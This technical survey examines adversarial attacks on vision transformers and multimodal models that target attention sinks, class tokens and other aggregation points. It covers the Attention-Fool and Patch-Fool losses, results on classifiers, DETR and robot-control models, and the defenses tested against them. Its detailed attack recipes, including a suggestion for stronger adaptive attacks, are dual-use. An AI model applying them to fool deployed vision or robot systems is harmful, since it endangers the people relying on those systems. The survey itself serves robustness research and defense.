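# Adversarial attacks on the tokens where multimodal models concentrate information

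## Where a multimodal model concentrates information, and how attacks on it are compared

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images, so a user can give it a photograph and a question and get a written answer. Like other neural networks, it is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model go wrong. Many attacks disrupt the whole internal representation of the image or directly target the final answer. Others target an aggregation point, a position inside the model that gathers information from many other positions or through which later computation must read it. In this context, "information bottleneck" means such a position, not the information-theoretic training principle of the same name. Whether targeting these few positions does more damage for the same change to the image, and whether defenders could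 guard them, depends first on what the positions do.

### From pixels to tokens

The image first goes through a vision encoder, usually a vision transformer. The encoder cuts the image into equal squares and multiplies the pixels of each square by a learned matrix, which gives one vector per square, called an image token. An image of H by W pixels cut into squares of side P yields N = HW/P² tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of this research, cuts images of 336 by 336 pixels into 14-pixel squares, which gives 576 image tokens. The encoder's layers process these tokens, and then a small network called a projector maps each one to the vector width that the language model expects. The language model receives a single sequence of system instructions, image tokens and the user's text.

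Each position in that sequence holds a vector, its hidden state, which every layer updates. Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. Three learned matrices turn each hidden state into a query, a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, give the standard formula as

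$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

The dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j measures how well the two match. Dividing by the square root of d_k, the dimension of the keys, keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides the results by their sum, so each row's weights α_ij are positive and add up to one. Position i then receives the sum of all values v_j, each multiplied by its weight α_ij. A layer does this in several heads at once, each with its own matrices.

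M is the attention mask. The vision encoder has no mask, so every image token can attend to every other. In the language model, M is minus infinity wherever j comes after i. This sets the corresponding attention weight to zero, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

The first token of the system instructions comes before the image, so the mask prevents an altered image from changing that token's hidden states. The image can still change how much attention the token receives. The last token of the prompt comes after everything else, so all the earlier tokens, including the image's, can influence it.

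### The aggregation points

The class token is an extra token that a vision transformer processes alongside the image tokens. It doesn't correspond to any one patch of the image, and training makes it summarize the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) compared it with ordinary image tokens in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels. A linear classifier given only the class token predicted the right ImageNet category 86.0% of the time, against 65.8% for one given a single ordinary image token. On a dataset of aircraft models, the figures were 87.3% and 17.1%.

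The same experiments revealed summary tokens that nobody had designed. About 2% of DINOv2's output image tokens have a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the rest. They sit mostly in flat background, where neighbouring squares of the image look alike. A linear probe recovers an ordinary token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's only 22.8% of the time. Yet a single high-norm token is enough to identify the aircraft pictured in 79.1% of cases. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained encoders discard the local content of redundant squares and reuse their tokens to store global information. They therefore added registers, extra tokens with no image content, which the encoder can use for this purpose and which they discard at the output. Adding registers eliminated the high-norm image tokens.

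Registers were introduced as a fix but have since become a functional part of the model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the high-norm tokens to a sparse set of neurons and showed that one can add registers to a trained model without retraining it. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design, includes four registers by default. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) keeps its registers instead of discarding them and uses them to exchange global information between the frames of a sequence, so they carry content that downstream applications read.

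In language models the best-known aggregation point is the attention sink, a token that receives far more attention than its content warrants. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run models on endless text while keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) rose to 5,158. When they also kept the first four tokens of the text, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needs tokens at the start of the text, but their content makes little difference.

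Their explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to place its weight somewhere, and every later position can attend to the first tokens.

Image tokens can become sinks too. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found a few image tokens that draw strong attention from every word of the text, whichever word it is. These tokens show massive activations, a handful of hidden values orders of magnitude larger than the rest, in the same two dimensions as the token that opens the text. Most of them lie in the background. (Massive activations may also protect a model in some circumstances, so their presence alone does not mark a weakness.)

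*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) identified a second group of sinks in the same model. These start as the encoder's high-norm tokens, typically three to five per image, which pass through the projector and become sinks in the language model too. Their massive activations are in different dimensions from those of the first group. Over 1,000 image-question pairs, an ordinary image token received 0.15% of the reply's attention, compared with 1.13% for a sink inherited from the encoder and 1.27% for one that arose in the language model.

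The last prompt token matters because the model computes the first word of its reply from the hidden state at that position. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) traced how information reaches that position in several LLaVA models by blocking attention between chosen groups of tokens, layer by layer. General information about the image moves into the question's tokens in the lower layers. Details of the objects the question is about follow in the middle layers, and the combined result reaches the last position only in the higher layers.

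The remaining case is a compressed token set. Visual token compression drops or merges image tokens to save computation, which does little harm because many of them contribute little. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) puts about 40% of image tokens in this group. Some are sinks, and others are "dead" tokens that attract almost no attention and barely affect the output. After compression, the model has only the remaining tokens to represent the image. A rule picks these tokens for each input, so this aggregation point, unlike a class token, is not fixed in advance.

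### Attention received, information held, causal need

Ranking positions by attention weight can mislead badly, because a position passes on its weight multiplied by its value vector. A sink with weight 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.05, while a token with weight 0.05 and a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.1. Kang and colleagues measured this product for image tokens and found that sinks contribute clearly less than other image tokens, despite the high attention they get. Masking the sinks had little effect on benchmark results, while masking the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop.

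A sink with a small value still matters because it takes a large share of the softmax, which moves to other tokens if the sink is removed. In text, removing all the initial tokens severely damages the model's predictions, as the perplexity figures show. Removing the language model's image sinks seems harmless. When Fan and colleagues did this, the freed attention moved to sink tokens in the system instructions. An attacker could therefore use a sink by changing either what it passes on or how much attention it takes from other tokens.

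*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) separates the three properties most clearly. It covers Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch to read and generate both text and images, and models such as LLaVA that add an encoder to an existing language model. In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token receives between 66% and 86% of the attention that text pays to the image. Yet that token holds almost no information about what the image shows, since images of the same animal do not have similar hidden states there. The marker token that closes the image gets less attention in those layers, but its hidden states do group images by content. Blocking the text's access to the marker hurt Chameleon's performance more than blocking its access to every image token.

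| Model | Intact | Closing marker blocked | All image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.25 / 0.04 | 0.40 / 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.80 / 0.98 | 0.80 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.01 |

*Scores on visual question answering / captioning of MS-COCO photographs, from Serra and colleagues.*

Emu3 is a partial case, since losing the image tokens hurts its question answering more than losing the marker does. LLaVA has no such gate. Replacing the marker's hidden state with one from a picture of a different animal switched the predicted animal about 90% of the time in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, and had no measurable effect in LLaVA. The paper mentions this as a possible vulnerability but did not test it. The experiment edited the hidden state directly, while an attacker who controls only the picture would have to find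 pixels that produce the same edit.

Evidence conflicts on how much the encoder's high-norm tokens reveal about a particular image. Luo and colleagues decoded these tokens into words and found the image's main object far more often than in ordinary tokens. The model still did well on broad questions about simple scenes when given only these few tokens as input. Fan and colleagues, also using LLaVA-1.5-7B, found that the average high-norm token was nearly identical across 1,000 images, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, and concluded that such tokens carry little information about any particular image. Removing them together with the language model's own sinks changed the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 52.8.

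The removal result looks solid, but it shows only whether the model needs the removed tokens, not whether they summarize the image. They could hold a summary that is redundant because the other 570 or so tokens contain the same information. The similarity result is weaker than it looks, because two vectors that share a few enormous values point in almost the same direction even if they differ everywhere else. The two groups also used different norm cutoffs, 100 and 75. The tokens probably do contain coarse information about the image, and the model can probably do without it.

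Definitions cause trouble in other papers too. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers, so every model has outliers by definition. Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025) report in *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* that dense image-token sinks in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5 are associated with fewer hallucinations, which seems to contradict the view of sinks as waste. But their threshold is so low that a head spreading its attention evenly over the sequence would pass it. Their dense sinks are therefore closer to broad coverage of the image than to concentration on a few tokens.

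A model can use a route for information without needing it, because it may have another route to fall back on. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, ran two kinds of experiment on Qwen3-VL-4B that show the difference. When they blocked the direct route, in which the last token reads the image tokens, accuracy at recognising objects in photographs rose by 1.4 points. They then ran the model on one image while giving the question's tokens hidden states from another, so that the two sources disagreed, and 97% of answers followed the image tokens. The model therefore normally uses the direct route to recognise objects, and falls back on the question's tokens when that route is blocked. For spatial relations ("is the cup left of the plate?"), the normal route runs through the question's tokens, and 91% of answers followed those.

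This matters for attacks because an attacker usually leaves a position in place but corrupts its content, which resembles the swap much more than the block. A model that is barely affected by the removal of a token may still rely on that token when its content is false.

Where a model concentrates information also depends on the layer. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed models objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and then inserted hidden states from a run on the normal picture. They inserted these at about the layer where the image evidence begins to outweigh the expected answer. Replacing only the last token's state flipped 0 to 1% of answers. Replacing the whole sequence flipped 60 to 84%, and the image tokens accounted for nearly all of that effect. The answer will later form at the last token, but at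 that layer the token holds almost none of the evidence. The effect of an attack on "the last token" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the layer.

### Attacks, budgets and access

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, define an adversarial input as x + δ, the original plus a perturbation δ, where the size of δ must stay within a budget:

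$$\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The value of p determines how the size of a perturbation is measured. With p = ∞, the usual choice for images, ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, which is hard to see. With p = 0, the budget limits how many values change, but not by how much. An adversarial patch is close to the p = 0 case, because the attacker can freely set the pixels in a small region of the image. The patch is visible, but an attacker can print it and place it in a scene.

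In an untargeted attack, the attacker chooses δ to make the model's output as wrong as possible, and in a targeted attack, to bring the output as close as possible to a chosen one. Both commonly use projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the objective changes with each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that improves the objective, clips the result back into the budget and repeats.

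That method needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. Without it, an attacker can send the target many queries and learn from the replies, or can craft the input on a substitute model and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume no inside knowledge of the target, 16 assume full access, and the rest are in between or mixed. Transfer is especially important for attacks on aggregation points because these are internal features. An attacker can compute an objective on an aggregation point only in a model whose internals are accessible, and must rely on the target having a similar one.

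### Which pixels change, and what the objective names

Two decisions define an attack on an image, and they are independent. One concerns the pixels: a few without limit, or all of them slightly. The other concerns the objective. Let h_j(x) be the hidden state at position j for image x, and D a measure of distance. An attack on a single position p can maximise

$$D\big(h_p(x+\delta),\,h_p(x)\big)$$

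or, instead, the attention that p receives. An attack on all features sums the same distance over every image token. An attack on the output uses only the loss on the final answer and ignores the inside of the model. An aimed attack is one whose objective names an aggregation point. The other two are diffuse.

| | Objective names an aggregation point | Objective covers all image tokens | Objective covers the output |
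|---|---|---|---|
| **Few pixels, set freely** | A patch that draws the attention of every token to itself | A patch that displaces the features of the whole image | A patch that forces a wrong answer |
| **All pixels, within ε** | Faint noise that shifts the class token | Faint noise that shifts every image token | Faint noise that makes the right answer unlikely |

How many pixels an attack changes and which tokens it targets are separate choices. Class tokens and registers have no pixels of their own, so an attack can reach them only through the image tokens, and the best perturbation may well cover the whole picture. A small patch can also affect tokens across the entire image, because the encoder lets any token draw on any other. A study that compares an aimed patch with diffuse noise changes both choices at once, so its result cannot show which one caused any difference.

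### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between attacks requires equal perturbation budgets, which are hard to set because the size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. An image of 336 by 336 pixels in three colours has 338,688 values. Changing each value by 8/255 produces noise with a Euclidean length of about 18. A patch that flips pixels from black to white reaches the same length with 111 pixels, fewer than the 196 in a single image token. But the patch's largest change to any single value is about 32 times that of the noise. Either attack can appear more efficient depending on the norm, so claims about damage per unit of perturbation hold only between attacks under the same kind of limit.

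The attacks being compared also need the same access to the target. An aimed attack that uses the target's attention maps will usually beat a transfer attack built without access to the target, but the advantage may come from the access rather than the aiming. Differences in optimisation effort are harder to spot. More steps, more restarts or a larger set of training images improve almost any attack, and researchers have a strong incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with.

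The baseline should be a diffuse attack that is also optimised by gradient. Random noise is too weak a baseline, because networks tolerate it far better than optimised noise of the same size, and nearly any optimised attack beats it. A further control would run the same attack with an ordinary image token as the target, to isolate the effect of the choice of token. Kang and colleagues used an equivalent control when they compared masking sink tokens with masking random ones, and their result would have been hard to interpret without it.

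Evidence that an attack transfers has to come from models that were not used to build it, preferably ones with a different vision encoder. Many vision-language models share an encoder or use closely related ones, and success against a model with the same or a similar encoder is closer to a white-box result. The aggregation points also differ between model families, as Chameleon and LLaVA show, and they are changing as new models appear. Su and colleagues list recent language models designed to curb attention sinks. Qwen3-Next gates the output of its attention layers, while GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash learn a bias term that absorbs the surplus attention. An attack that depends on a strong sink in LLaVA-1.5 may have little effect on models designed this way.

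## One small patch that captures the attention of every token

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) introduced Attention-Fool, which turns an ordinary image token into an attention sink. They optimised a small adversarial patch so that all the other tokens would attend to the one token under it. They attacked image classifiers and an object detector, not vision-language models, but recent attacks on robots use the same idea. They also ran a well-optimised ordinary attack that didn't target attention, to measure how much of the damage came from drawing attention to the patch.

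### Earlier attacks on single tokens

Vision transformers are fragile when an attacker controls all the pixels of a token. Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, picked the tokens whose pixels had the largest loss gradients and changed only those, with no limit on the size of the change. Changing two tokens was enough to reduce the transformers' accuracy to about zero.

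In another of their tests, the attacker could alter 256 pixels, as many as one token covers. Scattering those pixels over the image reduced a vision transformer's accuracy to 6.0%, while packing them into one token reduced it to 13.6%. On a version of the model that takes larger images, packing did more damage, leaving 1.3% accuracy compared with 3.3% for scattering. The test used only 300 images, but it suggests that a patch is not a particularly efficient use of a fixed number of pixels.

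Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared transformers with convolutional networks they had trained in exactly the same way. An adversarial patch over one token fooled the transformer DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and the matching convolutional network, ResNet-50, on 30.6%. The attack was optimized only to change the output, but it also shifted the transformer's attention towards the patch. But the transformer attended less to squares that contained natural corruptions such as noise.

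Two further tests pointed to attention as the cause. Moving a finished patch by one pixel, so that it straddled two tokens, cut its success rate against the smaller DeiT-tiny to 2.5%. Moving it by 16 pixels, so that it covered the neighbouring token exactly, kept the rate at 29%. MLP-Mixer, a model that cuts images into the same squares but has no attention, was about as hard to fool as the convolutional networks.

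### Why ordinary gradients miss the attention weights

The output of an attention head is AXW_V, where A holds the attention weights, X the token vectors and W_V the matrix that produces the values. When an attacker changes X slightly, the product rule splits the effect into two terms:

$$d(AXW_V)=(dA)\,XW_V+A\,(dX)\,W_V$$

The first term, the attention term, is the effect of changing which tokens attend to which. The second, the value term, is the effect of changing the content that tokens pass on while the attention weights stay fixed. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the ratio of the attention term to the value term in the gradients of trained classifiers, and the median was between about 0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers. An attack that follows the gradient of the final loss will therefore work almost entirely by changing the content.

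Softmax causes this imbalance, as a small calculation shows. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 image tokens, and the class token makes 197. Suppose that a query gives one token a score of s and the other 196 tokens a score of 0. The weight on the first token is

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+196}$$

At s = 0 the weight is 0.5%. The token needs a score of ln 196, or about 5.3, to receive half the attention, and about 9.9 to receive 99%. The slope of the curve is α(1 − α), so raising the score by 0.1 adds about 0.05 percentage points of weight at the start, 2.5 points when the token has half the attention, and 0.09 points when it has 99%. An attacker who starts near s = 0 therefore gets almost no signal that higher scores would bring a large gain.

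The number of competing tokens has little effect on the scores needed. An image of 384 by 384 pixels gives almost three times as many tokens, but the scores rise only to 6.4 and 11.0.

The attention term is not negligible everywhere. In the last of the twelve layers, the ratio was 0.25 for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, and 0.10 for DeiT-B, a model of the same size with a different training recipe. Ordinary attacks can also move attention, but the small gradient means they need many steps. Gu and colleagues saw this happen in an attack of 10,000 steps.

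### When one key can capture every query

For a patch to capture attention, the key of the token under it must match nearly every query. Lovisotto and colleagues studied when this is possible in an artificial attention head. They drew random token vectors in which every feature had mean μ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplied each vector by −w, and the key matrix multiplied it by w. The attacker could change each feature of one token by at most ε, and succeeded if that token received at least 99% of the attention from at least 95% of the queries.

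They found that the attacker needed a smaller change when w was larger, when the vectors had more dimensions, and when the mean was further from zero. The reason follows from their set-up. If the attacker lowers every feature of the token by ε, the score that an average query gives it rises by

$$w^{2}\,\mu\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{d_k}$$

Larger weights and more dimensions amplify the same small change. The mean μ affects how many queries the change brings the key closer to. With μ = 0, the average gain is zero, because a change that brings the key closer to some queries takes it further from others. With a large μ, the queries form one cluster and the keys form another some distance away, so moving a key towards the query cluster brings it closer to almost all the queries at once.

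Trained vision transformers seem to meet all these conditions. Their vectors have many dimensions, and their normalisation layers usually add offsets that keep the mean of the inputs away from zero. The largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices measures how much they can amplify a change. It was 61 in the first layer of ViT-B and 175 in the first layer of DeiT-B, compared with 0.8 with random initial weights.

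However, these conditions do not predict which model is easier to attack. DeiT-B had the larger singular value in all six layers measured, yet it was much harder to fool than ViT-B. The artificial head also let the attacker change a token vector directly, whereas a real attacker has to find pixels that produce the change, layer after layer.

### The loss

Attention-Fool avoids the flat part of the softmax curve by working on the scores before softmax. Let p be the token under the patch, and let s_jp be the score that the query at position j gives to the key at p in head h of layer l. The attacker averages this score over all n queries and then combines the heads and layers:

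$$\mathcal{L}^{hl}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s^{hl}_{jp},\qquad \mathcal{L}^{l}=\log\sum_{h}e^{\mathcal{L}^{hl}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\log\sum_{l}e^{\mathcal{L}^{l}}$$

The attacker adds 𝓛 to the usual loss on the final answer and maximises the sum. Within a head, raising a score by 0.1 now counts the same whether the token holds 0.5% or 50% of the attention.

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth maximum. It gives most weight to the heads and layers where the attack is already working well, and some to the rest. A hard maximum, which uses only the best head, did much worse and left ViT-B with 45.5% accuracy. A plain average did about as well as the smooth maximum, so the exact form matters less than including many heads.

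A second variant targets the class token, an existing aggregation point, whereas the first variant creates a new one. Classifiers such as ViT and DeiT base their predictions on this token, so an attacker may not need the other queries. This variant replaces the average over j with the score that p receives from the class token's query.

Both variants depend on scaling the queries and keys within each head to an average length of one before computing the loss, which makes the heads comparable. Without this rescaling, the version that targets all queries left ViT-B with 81.6% accuracy, close to its 85.0% on clean images. Adding a badly balanced attention loss can therefore ruin an attack that works well without that loss.

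### Results on image classifiers

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs by placing a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top left corner, where it covered exactly one image token. The patch took up 0.5% of a 224-pixel image and 0.17% of a 384-pixel one. The ordinary attack used the same patch, number of steps and momentum, which averages successive gradients to steady the search.

| Accuracy (%) | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-B | DeiT-B-384 |
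|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 85.0 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary attack, no momentum | 13.5 | 31.2 | 36.0 | 58.8 |
| Ordinary attack with momentum | 3.1 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 41.7 |
| The same, plus all queries | 0.1 | 2.5 | 19.3 | 39.8 |
| The same, plus the class token's query | 0.1 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 40.6 |

*Accuracy under a one-token patch in the corner, from Lovisotto and colleagues. Lower means a stronger attack.*

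Targeting the class token's query helps most on ViT-B-384, where it cuts accuracy from 13.2% under the ordinary attack to 1.9%. On ViT-B, the ordinary attack already reduces accuracy to 3.1%, and targeting the class token's query lowers it to 0.1%. On DeiT-B, accuracy falls only from 16.8% to 13.1%, and targeting all queries weakens the attack. The difference on DeiT-B-384 is about one point, which is too small to mean much with 1,000 images. When the patch is in the centre, the class-token variant does worse than the ordinary attack on DeiT-B-384.

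In the DeiT-B rows, momentum alone lowers accuracy by 19 points, and aiming then lowers it by about 4 more. Comparing the full attack with an ordinary one without momentum would therefore have wrongly credited aiming with all 23 points. The tests don't show whether a much longer ordinary attack would close the remaining gap. This seems possible, because the small gradient slows the search without blocking it.

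The class-token variant did better than the all-queries variant on DeiT-B. This advantage could come from the class token's special role or from optimizing for one query instead of 197. Targeting the query of one arbitrary image token would help separate these explanations, but no experiment did this.

Targeting attention also did little to make the model predict a particular wrong class. The success rate rose from 42.7% to 43.6% on ViT-B and from 75.2% to 77.1% on DeiT-B, and fell slightly on ViT-B-384. The authors suggest that the two parts of the loss may need a different balance here. It's also plausible that capturing attention hides the rest of the image well but has little effect on which class the model predicts instead.

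The attacker in these experiments has the considerable advantages of white-box access, a visible patch, and a patch position that is fixed in advance and lined up with the token grid. Smaller patches are weaker, and an 8-by-8-pixel patch left ViT-B with 50.1% accuracy and DeiT-B with 65.3%. A gradient-free random-search attack left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy, even with a full-sized patch. Gu and colleagues found that patches made with an ordinary objective hardly worked on other images or other models.

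### The DETR detector

The strongest evidence for the mechanism comes from DETR, an object detector that runs a convolutional network over the image and then a transformer over the resulting grid of features. Lovisotto and colleagues tried to make it overlook objects in 100 photographs. They targeted one of at least 625 keys in the transformer's first layer and placed the patch near the top left corner of the image. They measured the damage by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding the right objects in the right places. They excluded detections that lay mostly under the patch, so the score reflects the rest of the scene.

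| Version of DETR | No patch | Ordinary attack | With attention loss | Attention loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 29.5 |
| R50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 15.0 |
| R101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| R101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 10.2 |

*Mean average precision with a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, from Lovisotto and colleagues. R50 and R101 are convolutional networks of 50 and 101 layers.*

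With the R101 network, adding the attention loss lowered the score from 31.8 to about 2. The score fell just as low with the attention loss alone, even though that loss doesn't use the detector's answers. Drawing attention to one corner was therefore enough to make the model miss almost everything else.

To test whether the chosen key was responsible, the researchers ran the detector on the patched image but replaced that key with the one from the clean image. The R101 score recovered from 2.1 to 48.9. The same replacement under the ordinary attack gave only 33.4, because that attack had spread its damage over other tokens. This shows that the two attacks work differently, which comparing attention maps could not establish.

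DETR may be especially vulnerable to this attack. The authors suspect that large activations from its convolutional network make the first transformer layer brittle, and aiming helped less with R50 than with R101. Still, the attack works on DETR, which has no class token, so an attack of this kind does not need one.

### Patch-Fool and the loss after softmax

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, developed a similar attack at about the same time. It first chooses where to put the patch, by finding the image token that receives the most attention in the fifth layer. Then it maximises the final loss together with the attention that the chosen token receives. The difference from Attention-Fool is that Patch-Fool adds up the weights α after softmax:

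$$\mathcal{L}^{l}_{\text{PF}}=\sum_{h}\sum_{j}\alpha^{hl}_{jp}$$

The gradient of each term with respect to its own score is α(1 − α), so this loss has the flat start described above. The attacker has little gradient to follow until the patch receives some attention.

The two parts of the objective can also conflict. On DeiT-B, an attack on the final loss alone left 22.1% accuracy. Adding the attention term without any correction weakened the attack, and accuracy rose to 63.5%. Fu and colleagues then removed from each attention gradient any component that opposed the gradient of the final loss. This lowered accuracy to 19.0%, about three points below the result with the final loss alone.

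Lovisotto and colleagues tested the Patch-Fool loss with their own optimiser and fixed patch position. The attack left DeiT-B with 52.9% accuracy and ViT-B with 17.5%, so it was much weaker than the ordinary attack with momentum. They took this as confirmation that a loss after softmax is the wrong choice. But the comparison may have been unfair to Patch-Fool, because 52.9% is closer to what Fu and colleagues got without the gradient correction, and Lovisotto and colleagues do not mention that correction among the parts they kept or changed. In each paper's own best version, aiming at attention made the attack between three and four points stronger on DeiT-B, whether the loss was applied before or after softmax.

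Choosing the position by attention helped only slightly too. It left DeiT-B with 22.1% accuracy, compared with 24.8% for a random position.

Fu and colleagues also tested Patch-Fool with a limit on how far each pixel could change. When it could alter the pixels of one token by at most 8/255, DeiT-S, a smaller relative of DeiT-B, kept 66.8% accuracy, compared with 6.3% when there was no limit. In a separate test, an ordinary attack spread over the whole image reduced the same model's accuracy to 11.4%, though it changed no pixel by more than 0.003, which is less than 1/255. Patch-Fool's effectiveness depends on being able to change the patch's pixels completely. When the change per pixel is limited, spreading the noise over the whole image is far more effective.

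### Changes to the architecture

If the danger comes from one token taking nearly all the attention, an obvious remedy is to stop it from doing so. Gu and colleagues proposed attention smoothing, which divides every score by a temperature T greater than 1 before softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ik}/T}}$$

In the earlier calculation, a temperature of 2 doubles the score the captured token needs, from 5.3 to 10.6 to receive half the attention and from 9.9 to 19.7 to receive 99%. Gu and colleagues report that smoothing made DeiT harder to fool at several temperatures and rarely reduced its accuracy on clean images.

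The argument that smoothing reduces the damage assumes that the attacker's scores stay the same. An adaptive attacker would optimise the patch on the smoothed model to look for higher scores. Smoothing might help with that search, because it moves weights away from the flat ends of the curve, where gradients are small. The description of the experiment does not make clear whether the patch was optimised on the smoothed model.

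Another remedy is to remove the class token. In *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) trained a small DeiT that averages its output tokens instead of reading a class token. Accuracy under attack rose from 22.3% to 28.4%, and accuracy on clean images stayed about the same. But that attack took a single gradient step over the whole image. Averaging would dilute the damage if a patch corrupted one token, but not if it corrupted them all. The DETR results also make it doubtful that removing the class token would stop Attention-Fool.

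Restricting how far attention reaches looks more promising against patches. Gu and colleagues found that Swin, a transformer in which each token attends only to others in a local window, was as hard to fool with a patch as convolutional networks. But Mao and colleagues found that local windows slightly reduced robustness to their whole-image attack. The findings are compatible because a window keeps a patch from reaching distant tokens, whereas whole-image noise is already present in every window. Vision-language models could not easily adopt this remedy in full, because their text tokens need to attend to the whole image.

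Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, also gives partial protection. In Fu and colleagues' tests, it raised the smallest DeiT's accuracy under Patch-Fool from 4.0% to 22.5%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by almost six points. A defender could also watch for a token that suddenly collects attention, as later detectors do, without changing the model.

### Patches against robot-control models

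The idea has spread mainly to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Attacks on these models use patches that work across many scenes and positions, so they do not rely on some of the assumptions behind Attention-Fool. Most tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated household manipulation tasks in four groups.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, combine an attention loss with several other losses. They select the instruction tokens that attend most strongly to the image and compare their attention with and without the patch. The loss rewards increases in the share of attention on the patch and penalises increases elsewhere. In the main simulated test, a patch made using OpenVLA reduced the success rate of a related fine-tuned model, OpenVLA-oft, from 98.25% to 5.75%. The best earlier objective reduced it to 41.25%.

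Their ablation suggests that the attention loss had little to do with this. It used a patch made on a version of OpenVLA trained with real robot data:

| Objective | Task success (%) |
|---|---|
| No patch | 97.0 |
| Full attack | 61.5 |
| Without the attention loss | 62.5 |
| Without the loss on image features | 85.75 |

*Average success of OpenVLA-oft over the four task groups, from Lu and colleagues.*

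Each figure is based on 400 attempts, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. Most of the transfer comes from the diffuse part of the objective, which pushes the features of the whole image away from their normal values.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) give attention a larger role in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*. Their loss rewards attention to the patch from the tokens that determine the robot's action. The patch covers 5% of the image, ten times the share in the ImageNet tests. OpenVLA failed every task under both this attack and EDPA, an earlier attack with no attention loss. On a different model, π0, an average of 63% of tasks failed under the new attack, compared with 46% under EDPA and 14% with no patch. This is the best sign that aiming at attention helps transfer, though the two attacks may differ in other ways. The new attack's larger advantage on OpenVLA-oft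 is harder to interpret because the researchers also optimised some patches on that model.

Images of attention concentrating on a patch are weak evidence that an attention loss matters. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which introduced EDPA, shows in its appendix that the instruction's tokens attend mostly to the patch in the first layer, even though EDPA does not optimize for this. Attention capture can be a side effect of a successful patch, as with the classifiers Gu and colleagues studied.

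Like Patch-Fool, these robot attacks compute their attention losses on the weights after softmax. So does *VLAGuard* (2026), which adds a smoothness term so that the patch prints well. The weak contribution that Lu and colleagues measured may therefore be due to the choice of loss, and a loss on the scores before softmax could do better. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead uses attention maps to decide where to put the patch, then optimises the patch to disrupt object recognition and alter the robot's path.

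Zhang and colleagues also built a defense on the same mechanism. They fine-tuned OpenVLA's vision encoder to make the action tokens' attention on patched images match the original model's on clean ones. They then optimised a new patch against the defended model. The average failure rate was 28.6%, down from 100% and close to the defended model's 23.5% with no patch. In one group of tasks, leaving out the attention part of the training raised the failure rate from 17.0% to 87.5%. On a real robot arm, a printed patch cut the success rate from 72% to 23%, and the defense raised it to 65%.

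These are good results, but the adaptive attack was probably too weak. It reused the loss on attention after softmax, which gives almost no gradient once a model has learned to ignore the patch. An attacker could instead compute the loss on the attention scores before softmax, or optimize only for the final action.

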